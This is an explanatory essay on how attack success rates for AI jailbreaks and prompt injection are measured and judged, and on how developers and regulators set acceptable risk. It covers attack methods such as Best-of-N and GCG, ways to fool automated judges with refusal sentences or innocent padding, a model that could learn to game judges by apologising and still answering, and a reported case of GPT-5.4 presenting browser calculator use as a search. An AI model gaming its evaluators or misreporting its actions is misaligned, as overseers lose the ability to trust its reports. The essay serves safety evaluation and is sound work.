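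Testers also have to decide how to count partial answers. In its newest test of influence campaigns, Anthropic counts partial help as harmful even when the model doesn't finish the task. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six automated judges by converting their different labels and scores to yes or no, and it counted "partially successful" as yes. One of the six, JADES, scores each response and uses 0.25 as the threshold for success. When JADES sorts responses into three categories, it adds a second threshold at 0.75, so a response that scores 0.5 is a success under one scheme and a partial success under the other. A developer that counted only full successes would report a lower attack success rate from the same responses.

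### Repeated attempts

The term "attack success rate" is slightly misleading because it usually means the share of goals achieved, not the share of attacks that worked. If an attacker asks for a phishing website 100 times and gets one, the attacker has achieved the goal even though only 1% of the attacks succeeded.

A small chance of success grows quickly with repetition. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds, so that 1 − p is the chance that it fails. If the attempts are independent, the chance that K of them all fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself K times. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

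1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.01, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding within ten attempts, 63% within 100 and 98% within 392.

Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because of a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which compared two attacks on Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Huang's method kept the prompt unchanged and varied the settings that control how the model picks its words. It generated eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per goal, and a scoring program selected the most promising one. The other method, GCG, refined a string of characters to add to the prompt over 500 steps, and the researchers then generated one response. Huang's method succeeded on 89% of the goals, and GCG on 31%.

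Those figures can't show which attack is better, because GCG had only one chance to produce a harmful response, while the other attack had 392. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that it would have been fairer to generate a response to each of 392 strings from GCG's 500 steps.

They then reran part of the experiment, with 49 responses to each prompt under every setting. The average success rate for a single attempt stayed at about 20% under nearly all the settings, but the rate for 49 attempts rose with temperature, a setting that makes the model's choice of words more random. An invented example shows how both can happen. If one prompt succeeds 40% of the time and another never does, the average is 20%, and only the first will succeed within 49 attempts. If each succeeds 20% of the time, the average is the same, but both will almost certainly succeed within 49 attempts. Higher temperatures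 made success less likely for many prompts but gave others, which had practically no chance before, a small chance that adds up over 49 attempts.

This also raises doubts about more elaborate jailbreaks. Chu and colleagues tested 17 methods on eight models, with about 50 attempts per goal, and compared them with a baseline in which they sent each harmful request once, unaltered. On the smallest Llama 2 model, the baseline achieved 31% of the goals. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same unaltered requests 50 times each at a high temperature and achieved 83%. The best jailbreak in the original study scored 88% on that model, and most of the others scored below 60%.

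The two teams used different judges, so 83% and 88% are only roughly comparable. The 83% may also be inflated, because judging 50 responses per goal creates 50 chances to mistake a harmless response for a harmful one. The result is still a strong reason for anyone who introduces a jailbreak with 50 attempts per goal to show that it beats 50 plain requests. Current models are much harder to jailbreak than Llama 2, but repeated attempts raise the measured success rate for them too.

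### Success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts

A developer can address much of this by publishing the attack success rate after different numbers of attempts. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 included such results from Gray Swan's older benchmark, which The Decoder reports as 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after 100. Because of the benchmark's grading errors, these figures are more useful for showing the effect of repeated attempts than for judging Opus 4.5.

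If every attempt at every goal had an independent 4.7% chance of succeeding, the formula would give about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The reported rate is a little lower than that at ten attempts and far lower at 100. One explanation is that some goals are much harder than others. If attackers had a 7.5% chance per attempt on 63% of the goals and no chance on the rest, the rates would be 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after 100, which is very close to what Gray Swan found.

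The other 37% of goals may still be achievable. If attackers had a 1 in 10,000 chance per attempt on those goals, the results up to 100 attempts would look almost the same as if success were impossible, but an attacker with 10,000 attempts would achieve most of them.

The attempts may also have been too similar. According to Anthropic, Gray Swan drew them from a competition and selected attacks that had worked on several models. If two attacks use nearly the same trick, they will tend to fail together, so the second adds little to the chance of success. Three numbers are too few to separate the effect of hard goals from that of similar attacks. An adaptive attacker who learned from each failure could produce the opposite pattern, with success rates above the formula's.

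Readers can't calculate the attack success rate for 100 attempts from the rate for one, and many developers don't publish both. In VentureBeat's comparison, OpenAI had published a single prompt-injection score for GPT-5.5, and Google had published none for its Gemini 3 models.

By July 2026, Anthropic had dropped the older benchmark because its models had scored near the best possible result for several releases. The replacement reports success rates after 1, 10 and 15 attempts. In September, the rates for Fable 5.1 were 0.1%, 0.7% and 1.0%. Most of the successful attacks came when the model was working from a computer screen, so the chances of success were uneven. The three rates are still about what equal chances would produce, because 15 attempts are too few to show the unevenness clearly when success is this rare. Anthropic also disclosed that it found only five successful attacks in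 7,124 runs, so a second test of the same size could easily find two or ten.

For some tests, Anthropic publishes both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. The last column of this table shows how many scenarios attackers would have broken if every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, calculated by applying the formula to the share of successful attempts. All four results are for models with reasoning on and no special protection against prompt injection.

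| Model and test | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Expected with equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, computer use, July 2026 | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | About 9 |
| Opus 5, coding, July 2026 | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | About 27 |
| Opus 4.8, web browser, July 2026 | 10 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | About 126 |
| Fable 5.1, computer use, September 2026 | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | About 2 |

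Opus 5 has almost the same attack success rate in the first two rows, but the risk to users is different. In computer use, all 15 or so successes came from one scenario, where attackers succeeded about 7.5% of the time. Customers whose work resembles that scenario face a real risk, while others may face very little. In coding, the successes were spread across about a third of the scenarios.

Counting successes by scenario instead of by attempt can change which model looks safer. In the September test of computer use, five attempts succeeded against Opus 5, all in one scenario, and two succeeded against Fable 5.1, each in a separate scenario, so Fable 5.1 did better by attempts and Opus 5 by scenarios. Anthropic sensibly treats the difference as noise, but a company less careful about statistics could choose whichever unit suited it.

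### Which system and which attacker

An attack success rate can also describe a different model from the one it is listed under. In the September coding test, 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. According to Anthropic, however, the fallback model, Opus 4.8, had handled 95% of the requests that got a valid response, and 9.77% of the attacks on it succeeded. Fable 5.1 answered only 369 requests itself, and none of those attacks succeeded.

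The 9.26% rate is a fair estimate for the product, since customers get the same filters and fallback, but it is nearly useless as an estimate for Fable 5.1 itself. Opus 5 sent 57% of its requests to an older model, so its rate also combines results from two models, in different proportions.

Gray Swan then ran a stronger attacker on the same 40 scenarios, after training it for longer and on more varied attacks. The attack success rate rose from 2.68% to 90.93% for Opus 5 and from 9.26% to 56.87% for Fable 5.1, so Fable 5.1 now had the lower rate. Both sets of results may be correct, because they estimate the success of different attackers. Anthropic considers the stronger attacker to have far greater advantages than a real one, since it trained on the test scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. Someone choosing between the two products would need to know which attacker is more like the ones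 they expect to face, which the percentages don't show.

### Errors by the judge

The people or programs that judge responses make mistakes of two kinds, and Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for their effect on a test with one attempt per goal:

expected rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Here, a is the true success rate by the criteria the testers meant to apply. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failed attacks that the judge counts as successes. The first half of the formula gives the successes the judge catches, and the second half its false alarms.

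In the paper's example, attacks succeed 50% of the time against each of two systems, and the judge classifies about 80% of the responses from each correctly. If the judge catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures on the first system, the measured success rate is 46%. If it catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures on the second, the measured rate is 60%. The second system looks more dangerous only because the judge labels its responses harmful more readily. A report that gave the judge's accuracy as 80% for both systems would not reveal this problem.

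Judges treat models differently in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a safe habit of Claude 2.1 for harmful behaviour but rarely made this mistake with other models. In the same study, a judge that followed fixed rules found that attacks succeeded less often against Claude Haiku (24%) than against Claude 3.5 Sonnet (40%), while a judge based on ChatGPT found the reverse (64% and 36%).

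A judge's accuracy also depends on the type of attack. Some jailbreaks add strings of nonsense characters, which can cause a model to produce rambling text that a judge mistakes for compliance. Huang and colleagues had to discard responses containing only a technical marker because their judge had counted them as successes. Using the same judge for every model and attack therefore doesn't make a comparison fair.

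False alarms distort the measured success rate most when real successes are rare, as they now are for the best-defended models. Suppose that attacks succeed 1% of the time, and that the judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures. Out of 10,000 responses, the judge flags 90 of the 100 real successes and 495 of the 9,900 failures. The measured rate is 5.85%, almost six times the true one, and about 85% of the responses it flags are false alarms.

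Such a judge also makes progress hard to detect. If the developer cut the true attack success rate tenfold, to 0.1%, the measured rate would fall only from 5.85% to about 5.1%.

Anthropic's browser test for Opus 4.5 used a judge of roughly this kind. Anthropic reported that the grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, caught nearly every successful attack but might raise false alarms, and called the result a conservative estimate of the model's resistance. That is true of a single rate, since false alarms can only raise it. But the rate with the improved safeguards was 1.4%, so if the grader wrongly flagged even 1% of failed attacks, most of the reported successes would be false alarms, and a reader could not tell how much the safeguards had helped. Anthropic also calculated each model's rate as a share of the attacks it encountered, because models took different routes through the websites. The rates for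 two models may therefore be based on different attacks.

If testers know both error rates, they can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate:

a = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example, this gives (5.85% − 5%) / (90% − 5%), or 1%. But small errors in the estimated false positive rate can change the result a lot. If people checked 200 failed attacks and found that the judge had wrongly flagged 10, its false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 9%. The true success rate could then be anything from zero to about 3.6%.

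### Judge errors with many attempts

Repeated attempts raise the chance of a false alarm as well as the chance of a real success. Suppose a model never gives a harmful response, but the judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If the judge's mistakes were independent, 50 attempts at each goal would produce at least one false alarm for 92% of the goals, and the model would appear to fail on all of those. Real judges tend to repeat their mistakes on similar responses, so the effect would usually be smaller.

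*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that harmless responses wrongly flagged by the judge inflated the success rate of Best-of-N, an attack that generates many variations of a request and counts as successful if the judge flags any of the responses. The researchers corrected for this by multiplying each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that really are harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of all the attacks before the correction and the lowest after it.

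But a judge's precision depends on how often attacks succeed, so testers can't simply carry it over from another study. The judge in the example above, which catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures, has a precision of about 95% when half of the attacks succeed and about 15% when 1% do. Using the precision measured on an easily broken model would make a well-defended one look much worse than it is. Multiplying by precision also ignores the successes that the judge missed.

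Judges can also mistake harmful responses for harmless ones. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) used 596 responses that people had already labelled. The researchers left the harmful text unchanged but surrounded it with innocent-sounding remarks, which changed the verdicts of general chat models acting as judges in 57–100% of cases, depending on the judge. Putting just one sentence of refusal before the harmful text changed the verdicts in 39–88% of cases.

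A classifier trained specifically to judge responses was much harder to fool, and the same tricks changed its verdict at most 6.7% of the time. But its weights are public, and an attack designed with them reversed 21 of 30 confident, correct verdicts.

These results matter even if nobody tries to deceive the judge. A model that learned to begin every answer with an apology, but still answered, would score better with many judges without being any safer. Developers who train a model against an automated judge may accidentally teach it to do this.

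### Harmless prompts and disagreement among people

Some test prompts don't ask for anything harmful, although calculating an attack success rate assumes that they do. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 prompts based on the usage policies of large AI companies, ten for each of 16 kinds of forbidden use. In some categories, including adult content, models answered 80–94% of the unaltered prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one prompt asked for tips on using adult dating apps and another asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Answering either one seems unlikely to break any company's policy.

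In the category of political activities, they judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts. Seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. Suppose a model refused the one clear violation and answered the other nine. The attack success rate would be 90%, although the model had committed between zero and seven violations. A better judge wouldn't fix this if its instructions were only to check whether the model had answered.

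Researchers estimate how often automated judges are wrong by comparing them with people, who also disagree with one another. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) used a common procedure in which a classifier judged all the responses, three people independently checked some of them, and the majority decided any dispute. Majority voting works well for correcting careless mistakes, because two people are unlikely to make the same one. It is less useful when all three people lack the knowledge to judge, as they might with a chemical recipe.

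Voting also can't settle a disagreement about what should count as a successful attack. If two people find a joke harmless and a third does not, it is labelled harmless, though three different people might have chosen the opposite label. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to speak of a judge's accuracy without clear success criteria. They may overstate this for extreme cases, because nearly everyone would recognise working ransomware as a success. But they are right about stereotyping and political persuasion, where an automated judge that agrees with the majority 95% of the time has mostly learned the labellers' opinions.

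Testers could at least report how often the labellers disagreed. A success rate of 10% is less reliable if they split on a third of the responses than if they agreed on nearly all of them, and a confidence interval won't show this. Anthropic gives margins of error for many of its results, such as 60% ± 14% for Fable 5.1's share of appropriate responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. Margins like this normally describe how much a result would vary if the testers ran more conversations of the same kind, not the chance that the judge, or the definition of "appropriate", is wrong.

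### What a report must state

Chouldechova and colleagues make four recommendations. Testers should define what they are measuring, make sure that the quantities they compare are comparable, check that complying with each prompt really would be harmful, and report the judge's errors separately for each model and attack. Together with the problems above, these suggest a minimum that any report of an attack success rate should contain:

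- The success criteria in words, including how the testers treated partial help, with examples from both sides of the line.
- Where the goals came from, how many there were, and how many a reviewer found to be clear violations, borderline or harmless.
- The version of the system, its reasoning setting and active filters, and the share of requests that another model answered.
- What the attacker knew, whether it adapted to the responses, and whether it had trained on the test scenarios.
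- The number of attempts per goal, and the results both by attempt and by goal, as counts as well as percentages. If the testers left out any attempts, they should say which.
- The result of sending the unaltered requests the same number of times, if the test concerns jailbreaks.
- The judge and its threshold for success, with its true and false positive rates on responses from this model to this attack, and the number of responses that people checked.
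- How many people labelled each response, and how often they disagreed.

To recalculate the rate, an outsider would also need the result of every attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many studies define their success rates ambiguously or leave the calculation out of the code they publish. The team ran new experiments because the existing records were not detailed enough to reanalyse. A regulator could require developers to record every result and show the records to an inspector, who could then check the rate without making dangerous responses or secret prompts public.

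A developer could report most of the items with almost no extra work, because it must already know how many attempts it made and which filters were on. Measuring the judge's error rates would take much more work. To know a false positive rate of about 5% to within one percentage point, people would have to read roughly 1,800 failed attacks, and repeat this for each model and each kind of attack. For biological or chemical weapons, the readers would need to be experts. The science of measurement is young, which is a fair excuse for uncertain error rates, but it doesn't explain why a company would publish a success rate without the number of attempts.

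## Deciding what result is acceptable

A developer could report every item on that list and still leave readers unsure whether its model was safe enough to release. An attack success rate of 1% might be excellent if the attacks are meant to elicit rude jokes, but alarming if they are meant to elicit help with nerve agents. Somebody has to choose a pass mark, the test result a model needs to count as acceptable, and even a perfect score doesn't make that choice obvious.

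### What a clean result proves

If a model has probability p of failing (giving help it should refuse) in each of n independent trials, the chance that it never fails is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so statisticians use 3/n as the 95% upper bound on the failure rate when testers see no failures.

With 3,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. If users send ten million similar requests a day, a model at that bound would fail 10,000 times a day. The true number could also be zero, and the test can't show which is right. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, testers would need 30 million clean trials.

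Even this calculation is optimistic. It assumes that the trials are independent, but 3,000 rewordings of 30 attacks may provide little more information than 30 independent trials, which would put the bound near 10%. It also covers only the kinds of request that the testers sampled. An attack that nobody tried might work every time, and more trials of the other attacks wouldn't reveal it.

Cars have pass marks even though no crash test covers every accident, but pass marks are harder to set for AI models. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) compares AI testing with the work of the US road safety agency, which runs cars with dummies inside into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. Unlike a car crash, an attack on an AI model can be aimed at its weakest point, and a method that works can be posted online for others to use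 against every copy of the model. Engineers can also check the dummies' injuries against those in real crashes, while AI testers have few records of real attacks to compare with their results.

### Forecasting rare failures

Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tried to predict failures too rare for an ordinary test to find (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025). They estimated each request's probability of getting a harmful answer, which can be tiny without being zero, and studied how the highest probability rises as the number of requests grows. In their model, log(−log p) falls linearly with log n, where p is the highest probability among n requests.

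Suppose, for example, that the most dangerous of 100 requests works one time in 10^6, and the most dangerous of 1,000 works one time in 10^4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the method assumes that it will shrink by another third each time the number of requests grows tenfold. The most dangerous of 100,000 requests would then work about 1.7% of the time.

The researchers tried this on older Claude models, with requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In their wider comparison, 72% were that close and 34% were too low, which understates the risk. They tested increases of up to a thousandfold, but going from 3,000 trials to ten million requests a day is more than a three-thousandfold increase. They also assumed that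 attackers don't adapt to the model's answers.

Estimating such small probabilities normally takes a huge number of samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to small open models without jailbreaks. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request.

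One team reduced the sampling needed to estimate a model's failure rate by altering its internal activity to create an unsafe version. They sampled from that version and weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it, compared with the unsafe version. If the unsafe version answers harmfully half the time, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to write those answers, the original's failure rate is about 1 in 10,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's parameters, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have.

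The same study gives a reason to distrust any forecast for a single wording. When the researchers asked Microsoft's Phi-4 for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated its chance of a harmful answer at less than one in a million. For an innocent rewording of the same question, the estimate was 19%.

Testers don't have to choose the wording of prompts if they use real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI removed identifying details from ChatGPT conversations and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred and compared these rates with the rates after release. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, they predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. Most predicted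 rates were within a factor of two to five of the actual rates.

The researchers' largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was on how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Overall, their forecasts for this model were no better than assuming its predecessor's rates would continue, although they were better than that assumption for the behaviours that changed most. They also warn that a simulation of one million conversations probably wouldn't reveal a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million.

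Forecasts of this quality could help a regulator with common problems, where a fivefold error may not matter much. They are much less useful against determined attackers, who look for a request that works instead of sending typical ones.

### Six possible pass marks

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends thresholds specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would reach the same conclusion. This is a good requirement, but the thresholds that are easiest to check tend to be the least connected to harm.

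A fixed maximum failure rate is probably the easiest criterion to check, and China has written such rates into a national test standard. An inspector can draw new prompts, run them and count the failures. But a developer can train its model on similar prompts, and a tester who favors the developer can choose easy prompts or a lenient judge. A single rate also counts a working recipe for nerve gas the same as an offensive joke, unless the rule sets separate rates for different harms.

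A regulator could instead require a new model to be no worse than the previous one. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), European transport rules contain a similar principle for new systems, and some AI developers use their own previous model as a baseline. Testers can check this by running both models on the same new test. But small declines can be hard to distinguish from random variation in the results, and they compound. If each release failed 10% more often than the last, the tenth would fail 2.6 times as often as the original model. A developer could also release one unusually weak model and look good by comparison for years afterwards.

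A model can also be compared with tools that are already available, since it adds little danger if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) allows the company to consider how much risk its models add to the risk from other developers' models, and Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Checking that a model adds little danger requires an uplift study, and developers can game the comparison by choosing the most dangerous rival model as the baseline. If they all do this, each release can be only slightly more dangerous than the last while the total risk keeps growing, which Ziosi and colleagues call a "boiling frog" dynamic.

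Regulators could require that breaking a model take a minimum number of expert hours or dollars, building on the measurements by AISI and FAR.AI. Independent testers would check this by trying to break the model within a set budget. Choosing the minimum also requires knowing how much time or money real attackers are willing to spend, which red-teaming can't measure. Forty hours of work might discourage a casual attacker but not a criminal gang. Slow testers and leaked jailbreaks can also distort the test result.

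OpenAI and Anthropic mainly use capability levels, which require safeguards once a model can do something dangerous. Testers check whether a model has reached a level by trying to bring out its abilities, which is called capability elicitation, so a developer can keep a model below a level by not trying very hard. Capability levels are also incomplete as a pass mark because they don't specify how good the safeguards must be.

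A limit on expected harm is the pass mark most closely connected to harm. Ziosi and colleagues give examples from older industries, such as US aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, recommends that AI developers define limits of this kind and use them to choose capability levels, but rely mainly on the levels because estimates of risk from AI are still unreliable. To check whether a limit on expected harm is met, a reviewer has to examine a chain of estimates, and a developer can game the limit by choosing favourable ones.

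### From an attack success rate to expected harm

The following invented case shows how much room there is. A developer wants to know how much damage its model would cause by helping unskilled criminals carry out ransomware attacks, which encrypt a victim's files until the victim pays. Testers with the same skills as these criminals spent one day each trying to get past the safeguards, and 25 of 500 succeeded. The expected harm per year is:

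N × s × u × D

The table gives a best guess and a plausible range for each input. The last column gives each input's share of the total uncertainty.

| Input | Best guess | Plausible range | Main evidence | Share of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N: people who seriously try each year | 2,000 | 200–20,000 | Account records, police reports | 60% |
| s: share who get past the safeguards | 5% | 3.4–7.3% | Red-teaming | 2% |
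| u: added chance of a successful crime with the model's help | 10 percentage points | 3–33 points | Uplift studies | 16% |
| D: average damage per crime | $200,000 | $50,000–$800,000 | Insurance claims | 22% |

The best guess is 2,000 × 5% × 10% × $200,000, or $2 million a year. It rests on several assumptions:

- Each person tries once a year, for about a day, and is no better at jailbreaking than the testers.
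- Nobody shares a working jailbreak.
- The developer doesn't ban anyone before they succeed.
- The value of u already allows for what these people could have done with other models.
- The average damage stays the same however many crimes there are.

If each range is a 95% range on a logarithmic scale and the inputs vary independently, the expected harm is between about $100,000 and $40 million a year. Red-teaming measures the attack success rate, but knowing that rate exactly would hardly narrow the range, because it contributes less to the uncertainty than any other input. Knowing the number of serious attempts would narrow the range to between about $300,000 and $13 million.

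If the legal limit on expected harm were $1 million, the developer could pass by assuming 500 attempts a year instead of 2,000, and an outsider would struggle to prove that assumption wrong. The best evidence about attempts is probably in the developer's records of blocked requests and banned accounts, so a regulator that wanted to use expected harm would need those records.

The assumption about sharing matters even more than the table suggests. If someone published a reliable jailbreak, s could rise from 5% to nearly 100%, and the best guess would rise from $2 million to about $40 million. The 3.4–7.3% range doesn't include this possibility, because it reflects only how many sessions the testers ran.

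### The cost of strictness

A developer can almost always lower its failure rate by refusing more. Suppose that 1,000 of ten million daily requests are malicious, and that a filter blocks 95% of these and 0.1% of the rest. It stops 950 malicious requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones. Tightening the filter to block 99% of malicious requests and 1% of legitimate ones would stop 40 more malicious requests a day and refuse about 90,000 more legitimate ones. That would be a bad choice if the 40 requests were for spam, but perhaps a good one if they were for help with a pandemic virus.

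A stricter filter mostly burdens people other than those it protects. A toxicologist, a nursing student or an administrator repairing a network loses an answer, while potential victims gain some safety without knowing it. Refusals can also cause harm. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that defenders have a brief opportunity to find and fix software flaws with AI before attackers have the same abilities, and a filter that can't recognise defenders slows them down.

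Anthropic's policy exempts trusted users from some filters. This helps researchers at well-known institutions, but it probably leaves more of the burden on students, freelancers and small companies that have nobody to vouch for them. Developers also bear some of the burden, because they lose customers and pay for monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring of training and testing uses about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors.

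A rule that penalised only harmful answers would encourage developers to build models that refuse whenever they are unsure. Regulators could reduce this problem by also limiting refusals of legitimate requests and testing the same version of the product against both limits. They would still have to decide how many students a model may wrongly refuse in order to block one criminal.

### Who should decide how much risk is tolerable

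Better measurement can't settle what result is acceptable, because reasonable people can agree on every fact about a chatbot or a nuclear reactor and still disagree about how much risk to accept. Ziosi and colleagues report that in the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Many industries also require companies to reduce risks as far as reasonably practicable. The nuclear limits depend on how much people value electricity and how much danger they will accept to have it.

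The strongest argument for leaving this decision to regulators is that the victims of an attack never agreed to the risk. A developer receives the revenue from a release but pays for only part of the damage, so it tends to accept more risk than the public would. Competition makes this worse, because a cautious company may lose customers to a careless one. A regulator can apply the same limit to both. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* calls regulators the most legitimate actors to define such limits. Even Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that third parties would probably be best placed to judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

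There is also a good argument for letting developers decide. They know their models best, see attacks as they happen and can change a filter within a day, while a threshold written into law may remain for years after it stops making sense. They also hear from customers they wrongly refuse, which gives them a reason to weigh wrongful refusals as well as missed attacks. The regulator may also be unable to do the job. ABC News reports that the US government's AI testing centre has a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and has stopped publishing its research. Martino Lena thinks it is overly optimistic to expect regulators to set fixed safety standards. She would have regulators list the points at which developers make value judgements and require an explanation for each one.

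The developers' argument is much stronger on how to turn a limit into a test than on how much harm is tolerable, because knowing how a model works gives a company no special insight into what risks other people should bear. Regulators could sensibly decide how much harm is tolerable and leave developers to propose test results that would meet that limit. Few governments have publicly set such a limit. The European Union's code of practice asks developers to justify their own acceptance criteria, and the United States has a classified threshold.

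### How developers' own frameworks decide

OpenAI and Anthropic rely on judgement for the most important decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the company doesn't deploy a model with "High" capability until its safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk of severe harm. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards to require. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical analysis, argues that this commitment doesn't amount to much without a required level of assurance.

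OpenAI changed its thresholds in that version. Fortune reports that the company had previously promised not to release any model above "medium" risk, but would now release more dangerous models if they had suitable safeguards. OpenAI kept two risk levels, High for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical for models that could create new ones. It also moved the risk of political persuasion out of the framework and into its other policies.

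In August 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking. This and the attack on Hugging Face led the company to pause one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and keep its largest planned training run on hold. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first Critical model, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was already rewriting its safety framework, most of which dates from 2023. It may have had good reasons, since few people in 2023 could have known what such a model would need, but outsiders can't hold a company to a standard that it rewrites as its models reach it.

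Anthropic once had a rule closer to a pass mark. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to deploy a model that was far enough below the capability thresholds, or that had crossed one but had the required safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a policy that calls for a "strong argument" that the model won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the company's assessment of the risk is adequate. If the case depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose, the board and a separate oversight trust must also approve it.

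Anthropic's new policy presents its strictest requirements as recommendations for the whole industry, and the company doesn't promise to follow them alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would determine how fast the field moves. This is plausible, but it is also convenient for a company that wants to keep releasing models, and every competitor can make the same argument at once.

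The policy contains some numbers, but they describe what a model can do and don't set a tolerable level of harm. A model crosses the threshold for automating AI research if, for example, it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.

Anthropic has changed its thresholds several times. According to the policy's change log, from Anthropic (2026), the company made these changes:

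- In March 2025, it added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes and divided its threshold for AI research into two levels.
- In February 2026, it rewrote the whole policy. Two weeks earlier, it had concluded that Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower of the two research thresholds, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like.
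- In April 2026, it defined the research threshold more precisely.
- In May 2026, it revised the threshold for help with new chemical and biological weapons.

Outside reactions to the rewrite were mixed. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the risk reports that Anthropic now promises to produce every three to six months, and prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep. It also warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle and criticises Anthropic for breaking promises that people had relied on in making important decisions.

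### Safety cases instead of a single mark

The strong argument Anthropic demands resembles a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Each developer has to prove a claim about its own product rather than reach a test score the regulator sets for everyone. A reviewer then looks for weak points in the proof.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) considers an AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. The main claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, doesn't raise expected harm above a set limit. To support this claim, the developer collects requests that a novice would need to make, pays a red team to get them answered and records how long this takes. Experts estimate how long real attackers would persist. Safeguards reduce the harm by making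 the project take longer than most attackers will tolerate.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten novices start such a project each year. With the assistant's help and no safeguards, the work takes 50 days, 40% of the novices persist that long, and 10% of those succeed, which makes 0.4 successes a year. If the red team's results imply another 100 days of jailbreaking, and only 5% of novices persist for 150 days, the figure falls to 0.05. Experts would expect 0.02 successes a year if the assistant didn't exist, so the assistant adds 0.03. If each success causes $1 billion of damage, the added harm is $30 million a year, which would be acceptable under a limit of $50 million.

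A reviewer can now see which estimates matter. If 15% of novices would persist for 150 days, the assistant would add 0.13 successes and $130 million of harm, and the case would fail. The result depends on a guess about how long criminals would keep trying, which no test of the model could check.

Besides the calculation, the developer must show that the red team is more skilled than typical novices, that the test requests are representative, and that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. The developer must also keep testing after release and correct any problem within a month. Clymer and colleagues simulated a jailbreak that suddenly defeated all the safeguards, and in their example the risk took three months to exceed the limit. They acknowledge that a month would be too slow for harms that an attacker could cause with a few quick requests, which may include some kinds of hacking.

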